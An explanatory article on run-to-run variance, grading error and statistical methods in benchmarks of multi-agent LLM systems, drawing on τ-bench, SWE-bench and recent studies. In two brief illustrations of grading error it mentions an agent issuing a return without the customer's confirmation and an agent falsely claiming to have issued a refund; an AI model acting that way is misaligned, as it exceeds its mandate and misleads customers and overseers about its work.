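# Run-to-run variance and judge reliability in benchmarks of multi-agent LLM systems

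## What does a benchmark of a multi-agent system measure, and where does noise enter?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it do things such as look up an order or run code. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or share state to complete one task. For example, one agent might plan while the others carry out parts of the plan. The framework is the software that assigns roles, routes messages, calls tools and determines when to stop.

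A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. Its headline score is usually the share of tasks that a system passes. Researchers use these scores to argue that one arrangement of agents beats another, or that this year's systems are more capable than last year's. A run is one complete execution of a system on one task, and a sweep is one pass over every task in the benchmark. Two sweeps of the same, unchanged system rarely produce exactly the same score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that people who evaluate language models had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments, and that they customarily printed the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was due to chance.

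The score also measures more than the language model. *MASEval* (2026), a software library for evaluating multi-agent systems, treats the complete system, including the framework, as the unit of analysis. Changing the framework therefore changes what the benchmark measures, even if the model stays the same.

### One request, from first message to grade

The customer-service tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) show well where noise enters. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle saves 54.04 and the exchange saves 41.64, so the correct outcome is the return.

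*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark, keeps this retail shop, with 115 tasks. In both versions, a single agent serves the customer. Suppose instead that a planner agent reads the customer's messages and assigns jobs to two worker agents, one for returns and one for exchanges.

A language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, from a written instruction about who she is and what she wants, so her opening message is randomly sampled and can vary between runs. The instruction tells her to mention both requests together. She presumably will on most runs, but on some she may ask about the bottle and leave the furniture for later. Barres and colleagues distinguish errors by the simulated customer that make the task impossible from harmless ones. They also note that the customer and agent could count as a multi-agent system, although the benchmark grades only the agent.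 The customer's errors can therefore lower the agent's score.

A model's output is not exactly repeatable even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how freely a model samples, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely fragment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists the causes of the variation: rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisations, and the way servers process many requests in one batch. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) traces where repeated runs of τ²-bench retail tasks began to differ. The model provider's interface offered no seed, a number that fixes the random draws. In the audited tasks, the first requests matched byte for byte, but the simulated customer's first message differed between runs. That message became the agent's input, so the conversations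 differed from then on.

The planner now has to divide the work. On one run, it asks both workers for the two amounts, compares them and requests a single return. On another, it tells each worker to do its half immediately. If the framework lets the workers act in parallel, which one finishes first can also vary. If the exchange goes through first, it uses up the one change allowed to the order, and the run fails. The design of the team determines whether a small difference in one agent's message grows or disappears as it passes to the next agent.

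The tools vary the least. In τ-bench, they are Python functions that always return the same result for the same call on the same database. Replacing them with a live web search would add another source of variation.

At the end, a program computes the grade by multiplying two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome that a human annotator prepared. The second is 1 if the messages to the customer contain all the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Grading the stored run again will give the same result, but that result can be wrong. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can pass even when the agent breaks policy, for instance by issuing the return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The annotator can also make mistakes. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models through multi-agent debate, used a release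 of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks.

Plenty of tasks leave no database to check. If the team had to write a market report, somebody would have to read it, and benchmarks usually give that job to a judge, meaning a language model that grades an answer or labels a trace. The trace is the record of messages, tool calls and results that a run leaves behind. (Names vary. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript" on its engineering pages, and some papers call a repeated sweep a "seed" even where nobody can fix the model's randomness.)

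### Random variation, chosen settings and grading error

Two laboratories can publish different scores for what looks like the same team of agents. The gap can come from random variation between identical runs, differences in settings, or grading errors. Repeating the runs removes only some of this gap.

Random variation is the variation that remains when a researcher holds fixed everything they can control. Bjarnason and colleagues measured it for single agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues graded by automated tests. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, framework and temperature through the benchmark ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For one combination at temperature 0, the lowest score was 19.8% and the highest was 25.2%, and a paper that reported only one run could have given either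 score. Because these were single agents on coding tasks, we can infer little from the size of the spread about a team of agents that serves customers. But averaging does reduce this kind of variation, so the mean of ten runs is more stable than the score from a single run.

Repeating a benchmark does not average out the effects of chosen settings, because every repeat uses the same ones. One such setting in τ²-bench is the model that plays the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used Claude Haiku 4.5 and stopped each conversation after 20 turns, while *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6 and a limit of 300 steps. The scoring method is also a choice. *MAD-OPD* drops crashed runs from the denominator, which it describes as the benchmark's default. If 100 tasks produce 50 passes, 42 failures and 8 crashes, the score is 50% when crashes count as failures and about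 54% when they are excluded. None of these choices is a mistake, but the only way to average over a setting is to vary it, for example by using several simulated customers or several wordings of the prompt.

Grading error has a random part and a systematic part. A judge that occasionally misreads a trace, in either direction, adds random variation, which shrinks with more runs. More runs don't remove a bias in one direction. If a judge passes every true success and also one failure in five, perhaps because it accepts an agent's false claim to have issued a refund, a team of agents that truly succeeds half the time will score about 60%, however many runs are averaged. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of position bias, where a judge that compares two answers favours whichever comes first. Such a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and a second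 judge may have the same bias.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual error estimates leave out the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its prompt, so they understate the uncertainty, and that this gets worse with more data. More data narrows the error bar without reducing the offset these choices introduce, so the bar ends up narrow and centered on the wrong value.

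### Standard error, pass^k, pairs and kappa

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if we reran the benchmark on a new, comparable set of tasks. For a success rate p on n tasks, with one run each, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A team that passes 50% of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 40% to about 60%, which is wide given that scores are often reported to one decimal place.

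Running each task several times reduces the standard error, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers to a given task. With K runs per task, the second part shrinks by a factor of K, while the first does not change. In his example, the tasks' true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5 points with one run per task and 3.5 points with four, and it approaches 2.9 points as the number of runs grows. Treating the four-run case as 400 separate tasks would understate the standard error, giving 2.5 points.

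Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. He adds that data noise is irrelevant to somebody who cares about these particular tasks and no others. That is rarely the position of somebody who wants to know how good a system is at customer service. (Wang also counts prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise, since one could in principle draw prompts at random. Where a researcher fixes one prompt for every run, it belongs with the chosen settings.)

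An average success rate can hide how dependable a system is, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k runs. If c of a task's n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, three successes in four runs give a pass^1 of 3/4. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 1/2, and pass^4 is 0. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. If two systems both score 50% on single runs, but one always solves the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on every task, their pass^4 scores are 50% and about 6%. That difference matters to a shop that has to serve every customer correctly. The older, similarly named pass@k is the probability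 that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it rises with k while pass^k falls.

When comparing two systems, it helps to give them the same tasks and look at the results task by task, which is called a paired comparison. Wang illustrates this with an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam removes that doubt.

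Pairing, or comparing two teams task by task, can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose team A passes 50 of 100 tasks and team B passes 60. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 7 points and a 95% interval from −4 to 24, so B's lead could be chance. If the teams had different outcomes on only 20 tasks, of which B alone passed 15 and A alone passed 5, pairing lowers the standard error to about 4.4 points and narrows the interval to roughly 1 to 19, which excludes zero. The share of tasks with different outcomes, here 20%, is the discordance rate. If it had been 50%, with B alone passing 30 tasks and A alone passing 20, pairing would not have reduced the standard error. Pairing helps to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both teams. It does not remove random variation between runs, since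 even two identical copies of a team would have different outcomes on some tasks.

Agreement between graders needs a correction of its own. Say that two raters each read 100 traces, each label 80 of them failures, and agree on 80. That sounds respectable. But two raters who handed out the same labels blindly would both say "failure" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "success" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and so would agree on 68% of traces by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

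κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The low figure here reflects real disagreement about successes. The raters agree on 70 failures and 10 successes, but the second rater accepted only half of the 20 runs that the first called successes. Many collections of traces consist mostly of failures, and in those, raw percentage agreement overstates the raters' reliability. But kappa can't detect a bias that both raters share, because a shared bias leads them to agree.

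### Capability measures and understanding measures

Everything so far concerns capability measures, which score how well a system does its task. An understanding measure scores how well people, or tools acting for them, can explain or predict what the system did. For example, a reader might be given the trace of a failed run for Mei Davis and asked which agent went wrong, and at which step. The reference answer might be that the planner went wrong when it gave both workers permission to write to the database. The share of such questions that the reader answers correctly is an understanding measure. This task is called failure attribution.

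A team of agents may pass more tasks this year than last while its traces become harder to follow. Reading the traces also helps in interpreting capability scores. The UK's AI Security Institute reads transcripts as well as counting passes, partly because a bug in the test environment can stop an agent from solving a task, and the pass rate alone would then understate what the agent can do.

Showing that capability has grown faster than understanding requires a capability score and an understanding score at each of two dates, and each of the four scores has its own error. Suppose a pass rate rises from 40% to 60% on 100 tasks, while the accuracy of people's explanations rises from 45% to 50% on 100 traces. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the samples are independent, the standard error is about 7 points for each change and about 10 for the difference between the changes.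 Capability rose 15 points more than understanding, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −5 to 35, so the data are compatible with equal growth.

Pairing can reduce the uncertainty in the capability comparison, since both systems can attempt the same tasks. It helps less with the understanding comparison, because a new system leaves new traces to explain. The calculation also leaves out any bias in the grading. If the maintainers of either measure change the judge or the reference labels between the two dates, the trend will include the difference between the old bias and the new one.

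## Does randomness grow as more agents take part?

Adding agents makes a system's score vary more from run to run only in some arrangements. Each agent adds random choices to a run, so people often assume that noise compounds with every agent. But ten agents that must all succeed behave quite differently from ten that vote, and both differ from ten that talk until they agree.

### Sampling and rounding

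A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. Suppose the planner in the Mei Davis example assigns a probability of 0.6 to a token that leads to "ask both workers for the amounts" and 0.4 to one that leads to "tell both workers to go ahead". Two runs then differ at this token 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a message of several hundred tokens contains many points where runs can differ in this way.

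Even at temperature 0, where no token is drawn at random, repeated runs can differ because the order in which numbers are added affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1001. The processors that run language models round in the same way. They also handle several requests in one batch, and the order of the additions can change with the other requests in the batch. The resulting rounding differences usually don't affect the text, but they can change which token the model writes when two are nearly tied.

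Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change between repeated runs. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with each test question batched alongside others. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved, and the shifts were about the same size in all four models. Fu and colleagues infer that if one model's scores are steadier than another's, it is probably because that model more often gives its next token a probability near 1 or writes shorter answers. Multi-agent systems tend to write a lot of text per task, so on this account rounding has many chances to change their output.

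Customers of a hosted model cannot control how their requests are batched. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, configured five such models to be deterministic and ran them ten times on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues studied single agents over 60,000 runs, using Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and Devstral-2, each in two frameworks. They found a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points between sweeps and also recorded where pairs of runs first differed. With DeepSWE-preview in one framework, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. With Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the first difference by a sentence or two in runs of thousands of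 tokens.

The standard deviation of scores between sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and was no smaller at temperature 0 for any pairing of model and framework. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0, with 20.4% compared to 31.4% at temperature 1 in the same framework.

A small difference early in a run can change its result. Qwen3-32B was asked twice, at temperature 0, to add a method to a class in Django, a library for building websites. The two runs matched for 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and passed.

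Flips like this partly cancel in the total score, because some tasks flip to a pass while others flip to a failure. In the other framework, DeepSWE-preview passed an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It passed 15.5% in all five runs and 52.9% in at least one, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed outcomes. The benchmark score still had a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

### From one agent's output to another's input

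In a multi-agent system, the changed token ends up in another agent's prompt. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some indication of how often that would happen, although its agents worked alone. Six models (four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. They filled in the details of those calls less consistently (0.69), and their closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

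In a team, the next agent reads that closing message, so it would almost never get the same input twice, even from an agent that followed the same procedure every time. Much of this variation may be harmless. The consistency of the details had no detectable relation to success, presumably because a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". However, when a model called tools in a consistent order on a task, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% otherwise. Vague requests made the details less consistent (0.52 against 0.72 for clear ones), so a planner that writes vague instructions will probably get more varied work from its workers.

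An agent's reaction can depend on how much the messages it reads vary. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, *ValueFlow* (2026) compared agents that received near-identical messages from their predecessors with agents that received varied ones. The average position in the messages was mostly the same for both groups, but the agents that read varied messages were easier to sway.

Simulated users and live tools add variation between runs from outside the agent team. In the τ²-bench runs that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy traced, the runs first diverged at the simulated customer's first message. A live database, search index or clock can return something new on every call. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a repeat is then a different experiment, unless the researcher freezes those inputs or replays a recording of them.

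The order in which agents speak can also vary from run to run. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems, with three to six agents each, at least 20 times per system. Most of the systems came from the example collections of popular frameworks. The researchers recorded which agent called which in every run, then compared pairs of runs from the same system on two measures.

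A link is a caller and the agent it calls. Jaccard similarity is the number of links that occur in both runs divided by the number that occur in either, regardless of order. The other measure is the length of the longest series of calls that appears in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of calls in the longer run.

Suppose the planner calls the returns worker on one run, then the exchange worker, and gets a reply from each before moving on. On the next run it calls the exchange worker first. Both runs contain the same four links, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/4 = 1. The longest sequence they share is one worker's call and reply, so the order similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Mei Davis's order allows only one change, so which worker the planner calls first could decide the grade.

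Across the 12 systems, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.86 and the average order similarity was 0.65. The agents mostly talked to the same partners on every run, but in a different sequence. A travel-planning system scored 1.0 on both measures because its framework made the agents speak in a fixed rotation. A fixed rotation removes variation in who speaks when, but what the agents write can still vary.

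Ma and colleagues also compared three of the systems across six base models. The order similarity was 0.97 for a document-retrieval system called CRAG and about 0.5 for two general problem solvers. CRAG has five agents and the others have three each, so the largest team had the most consistent order in this comparison. But the designs differ in much more than size, and the 0.97 is hard to reconcile with CRAG's low order similarity in the full set of 12. These measures also describe only which agents called which, so a system could score 1.0 on both and still pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

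### Chains

An added agent can add noise to a score only if its output affects what is graded. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a pipeline that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, removing agents that run after the ranking still changed the score by 1 to 2.5 points on 624 patients. Those agents could not have affected the ranking, so the change came from the one agent that produces it, which sampled a new output at temperature 0.3 on each rerun.

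Suppose n agents work in a chain, each succeeds with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and the run fails if any agent fails. The probability that the run succeeds is then p = 0.9ⁿ, and the variance of the pass/fail outcome is p(1 − p).

| Agents in the chain | Probability of success | Variance of one outcome | Standard deviation of a score on 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.0 points |
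| 3 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 4.8 points |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.0 points |

As agents are added, the variance rises and then falls. It peaks where the chain succeeds half the time, which here is between six and seven agents. A chain of 30 agents is quite predictable because it nearly always fails. Its standard deviation is only 2 percentage points, but that is still half of its 4% score.

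Differences in skill also compound along a chain, which the usual rule leaves out. If better agents succeed with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, a single agent's score rises by 5 points. On 100 tasks with one run each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points, so the improvement is hard to see. The score of a ten-agent chain rises by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, with a standard error of 6.8 points. In this range, the longer chain distinguishes the two kinds of agent better, even though its results are noisier.

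Adding a checker that misses some failures can raise both the score and the run-to-run variance. Suppose that a checker after each of ten agents catches half of the failures and gives the agent one more try. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.945 instead of 0.9, and the chain succeeds 57% of the time instead of 35%. The variance rises slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25, because the chain's success rate is now closer to 50%. If the checker catches every failure, the chain succeeds 90% of the time and the variance drops to 0.09.

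Noise does compound when errors add up instead of ending the run, as when agents pass along a running estimate and each introduces a small error. The variance of the sum of n independent errors is n times the variance of one, so it grows with every agent added. Averaging several agents at each step counteracts this. With four independent agents, a chain should accumulate twice the error of the averaged version. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a measured ratio of 1.77 between a chain and a star, in which a central agent combines the others' work.

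### Votes among copies

Voting is the textbook way to damp noise. If three independent agents are each right with probability 0.9, their majority is right with probability 0.972, and the variance of the outcome falls from 0.09 to 0.027. (If each is right with probability 0.4 on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting then makes things worse.)

A vote can also mix different models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) combined GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On one set of cases, GPT-5-mini alone failed 0 of 70, Gemini 7 of 69 and Qwen 30 of 70, while the vote failed 1 of 70. Voting protected the system from its weakest model, but these results don't show that it beat GPT-5-mini alone.

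The textbook result needs independent errors. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' outcomes, so that 0 means independence and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance of the share of N agents that are right is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

As the number of agents N grows, this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ, which is zero only if ρ = 0. The effective number of independent agents is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred agents provide less information than two independent ones.

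Copies of one model that answer separately don't influence each other, but their errors still correlate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that this happens because tasks vary in difficulty and the same ones are hard for every copy. For such copies, the correlation ρ is the variance of the model's success probability across tasks, divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average success probability.

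Majority voting can make scores vary less between sweeps without raising the average score. Suppose a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. One agent scores 50% on average, and on 100 questions its score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points between sweeps. If 15 copies vote, the majority is right 95% of the time on the easier half and 5% of the time on the harder half. The average score is still 50%, but the standard deviation between sweeps falls to 2.2 points. The standard error for a fresh set of 100 questions stays at 5 points, because it also depends on how many hard questions the set contains.

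A low effective number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will change on a rerun. It means that the extra copies add little information beyond what the first agent provides.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same pattern in teams of up to 30 copies, using 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. (The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, which keeps scores low.) At least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of problems, but voting achieved almost none of that possible gain. Copies tend towards whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. On Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate, errors that the copies shared made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the error by only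 about 6%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two such estimates from the same model, so 30 agents count as only 1.10 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so by the same formula, mixing models raises that count only to about 1.65. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between those that share a developer or an architecture. In teams built from the best available models, the agents' errors may therefore be less independent.

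Some published estimates of how many independent evaluations a group of models provides are probably too low. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), votes from five different models carried as much information as about 1.6 independent evaluations. That figure seems to come from the correlation between the votes. Five perfect classifiers would also vote alike, so agreeing on the right answer lowers the estimate just as sharing mistakes does.

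### Agents that talk before they answer

Conversation makes agents' answers depend on one another in a way that the answers of separate copies don't. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of 1 to 30 agents answer, read one another's answers and revise twice. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama, Ministral and Gemini models as checks. They computed an effective team size from how varied the final answers were. For debating teams, this levelled off at about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems with free-form answers. On the same maths problems, 30 agents that revised without seeing relevant messages from others reached an effective size of about 6. Teams that mixed three model families did better than teams of copies.

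These figures do not measure noise. On MMLU-Hard, one of the two multiple-choice sets, the agents agreed almost completely before any discussion (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) because the model's responses to those questions hardly varied. On the maths problems, the responses did vary, and debate raised agreement within a run from 0.51 to 0.78. Effective team size does not measure whether two separate runs would reach the same answer.

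Whether agents decide independently can make a large difference. If 11 agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time. If they all defer to whoever speaks first, the team is right 60% of the time and its answer varies between runs exactly as much as a single agent's, even though the agents all agree by the end of every run.

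*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effective number of agents in a group. If agent i's initial information gets weight qᵢ in the group's final estimate, and the weights sum to 1, the effective number is 1/Σqᵢ². Twenty-four equally weighted agents count as 24, but if one of them has half the weight and the other 23 share the rest, the group counts as fewer than four. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, groups followed a confident but wrong agent at the centre of the network, and adding agents did not dilute that agent's influence. This held at every group size tested, from 6 to 16 agents in a social deduction game and from 8 to 24 in a puzzle where each agent holds one clue.

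### Starting conditions and direct measurements

Liu and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 and repeated each condition five times with new tasks and new positions in the network. The spread in their results therefore comes mainly from starting conditions and hardly from sampling. Other experiments also suggest that starting conditions can matter more than sampling. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), 16 agents searched a grid for high payoffs and could see their neighbours' results. Sampling produced almost no variety at the outset, as 7,677 of 7,680 first moves went to the exact centre of the grid. Telling the agents to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, while rearranging the network of who sees whom changed it by less than 3.

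Sampling noise can also look like a stable difference between agents. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated traffic in which language models drove the cars. Some cars seemed to have their own driving style within a run, but those styles did not carry over to the next one. A single trace was therefore not enough to identify a particular agent as the cautious one.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) is one of the few papers to measure directly how much a multi-agent system's task scores vary when the same tasks are repeated. The system has three agents that plan and supervise, and they create further agents to write and run code. Over repeated runs, 78% of tasks had the same outcome every time, and the overall pass rate stayed within 4 points either way. The 78% may overstate the system's stability, because tasks look more consistent when they are repeated only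 a few times. If run three times, a task that passes 90% of the time would have the same outcome every time in 73% of cases. The 4-point variation is similar to the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found for single agents, but the tasks and models differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra agents.

None of these studies varies only the number of agents and measures how much the task score changes between identical runs. The closest is *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, in which Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let models talk freely without a task. They represented each run's text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured the distance between runs. Neither a single agent nor groups of five or ten produced a significantly greater distance than the standard groups of three. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary far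 larger but brought the runs closer together in meaning, with the distance for Phi-4 falling from 0.45 to 0.02.

That is weak evidence against the idea that each added agent makes runs differ more, because most conditions had only three runs and a real increase could easily have gone undetected. Free conversation also has no pass or fail, so a small difference in meaning that would flip a grade in a customer-service task would barely affect the results here. The experiment does have the advantage of including recent models. The main simulations included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the tests of group size and temperature used GPT-5.6 Luna alongside older models. Most of the other results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

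## How far apart can two equivalent set-ups score by chance?

The most direct way to measure a benchmark's noise is to compare a system with itself. Two set-ups are configuration-equivalent if they build their requests to the model identically, so any gap between their scores is noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested two ways for agents to warn each other about dead ends and detected no benefit. They then noticed that their set-ups had scored up to 18 points apart before any warning existed, when the set-ups were still configuration-equivalent.

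### Three protocols that start out the same

Suppose two agents are booking parts of the same trip. One tries to book a flight, finds no seats and moves on without reporting the failure. The other, unaware of this, tries the same booking moments later and also fails. A shared record of failed actions might prevent this.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested the idea on 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 playing both the agent and the customer. The agent attempted each task twice. If an attempt failed, the framework saved its last three tool calls in a record for that task, so the "other agent" here is really an earlier attempt at the same job. Three protocols treated the record differently:

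- Under "no coordination", nobody reads the record.
- Under "pull", the agent's instructions for the next attempt begin with a summary of the recorded failures.
- Under "intercept", the framework compares every tool call with the record and adds a warning to the tool's reply if the same call, with the same details, is in it.

The record is empty during the first attempt (trial 0), so pull has nothing to summarise and intercept has nothing to match. Both should therefore behave exactly like no coordination.

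The authors read the code to confirm that the three protocols used the same instructions, tool list, sampling settings and message format. They also compared hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one byte of the data changes. For ten tasks, they hashed four components of the first request under each protocol, and all 40 sets of hashes matched. The hashes of 30 opening requests to the simulated customer, captured from live traffic, also matched. They did not hash the requests from the main experiment. They regard only the comparison between no coordination and intercept as clean, because pull still runs its prompt-editing code on every turn, even though that code returns the prompt unchanged.

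They name four ways two such runs might differ. The first request could differ, though the hashes rule this out for the audited tasks. The provider's interface could introduce randomness, and the conversation could drift after the simulated customer's first message. They also suspect that pull's extra code has a small effect.

### An 18-point gap that did not come back

The authors ran the whole experiment twice on the same 100 tasks. For first attempts, the table gives the number of tasks that only one of the two protocols passed, then the gap in percentage points.

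| Contrast (first attempt only) | First sweep | Second sweep | Both sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination vs intercept | 21 vs 11, +10 | 13 vs 13, 0 | +5 |
| Pull vs no coordination | 18 vs 10, +8 | 15 vs 18, −3 | +2.5 |
| Pull vs intercept | 27 vs 9, +18 | 18 vs 21, −3 | +7.5 |

For the clean contrast, the 95% interval over both sweeps is −2 to +12 points, which is compatible with no difference, as expected for equivalent set-ups.

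The authors tested each gap with a sign test, which ignores the tasks on which two protocols agree and counts how many of the rest each protocol wins. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each protocol were equally likely to win each of those tasks. They multiplied each p-value by three, a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons in each sweep. The 18-point gap between pull and intercept had a corrected p-value of 0.012, well under the usual limit of 0.05, so pull's extra code seemed to affect the score after all. In the second sweep the gap was −3 points, and they withdrew that explanation.

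The overall scores of the first sweep were misleading. Across both attempts, pull passed 58% of runs, no coordination 54% and intercept 49%. But on the second attempt, when the warnings were available, all three passed 54%. Pull's whole lead came from the first attempt, where it passed 62 tasks and intercept passed 44.

We can also compare the no-coordination protocol with itself, since its second attempt is a plain repeat of the first. In the first sweep, it passed 54 tasks on each attempt and 38 on both. It therefore passed 16 tasks only the first time and another 16 only the second time, so the two attempts had different outcomes on 32% of tasks. No coordination and intercept also had different outcomes on 32% of tasks in their first attempts, so the difference between the two protocols was no larger than the difference between two attempts with no coordination.

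### The standard error of a paired gap

How large a gap should we expect from disagreement at this rate? Score each task +1 if only system A passes it, −1 if only system B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap g. If d is the discordance rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√((d − g²)/n)

For the comparison of no coordination with intercept in the first sweep, the standard error is √((0.32 − 0.01)/100) = 0.056, or 5.6 points. The 10-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and two identical set-ups would differ by at least that much about once in nine comparisons. Over both sweeps, the discordance rate was 0.29 across 200 pairs of runs, so the standard error falls to 3.8 points and the interval runs from −2 to +12 points.

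If there is no true gap, g² drops out, and the typical gap, counted in tasks, is the square root of the number of tasks with different outcomes. With 32 such tasks, that is between five and six tasks. On a benchmark four times the size with the same discordance rate, it would be about 11 tasks, but only 2.8 percentage points.

The 18-point gap is harder to put down to luck. Pull and intercept disagreed on 36 tasks, so a typical chance gap would be six points, a third of the one observed. Two identical set-ups would differ by 18 points or more in about one comparison in 250. Each sweep of three protocols allows three comparisons, though, and people naturally notice the largest gap. With this much disagreement, the best of three identical protocols should lead the worst by about 7 points on average, so 18 is still unusual.

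A constant effect of pull doesn't explain the results well either, since +18 and −3 are about 2.5 standard errors apart. The results could be due to chance. Something could also have affected many tasks at once, such as a change on the provider's servers while one protocol was running. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

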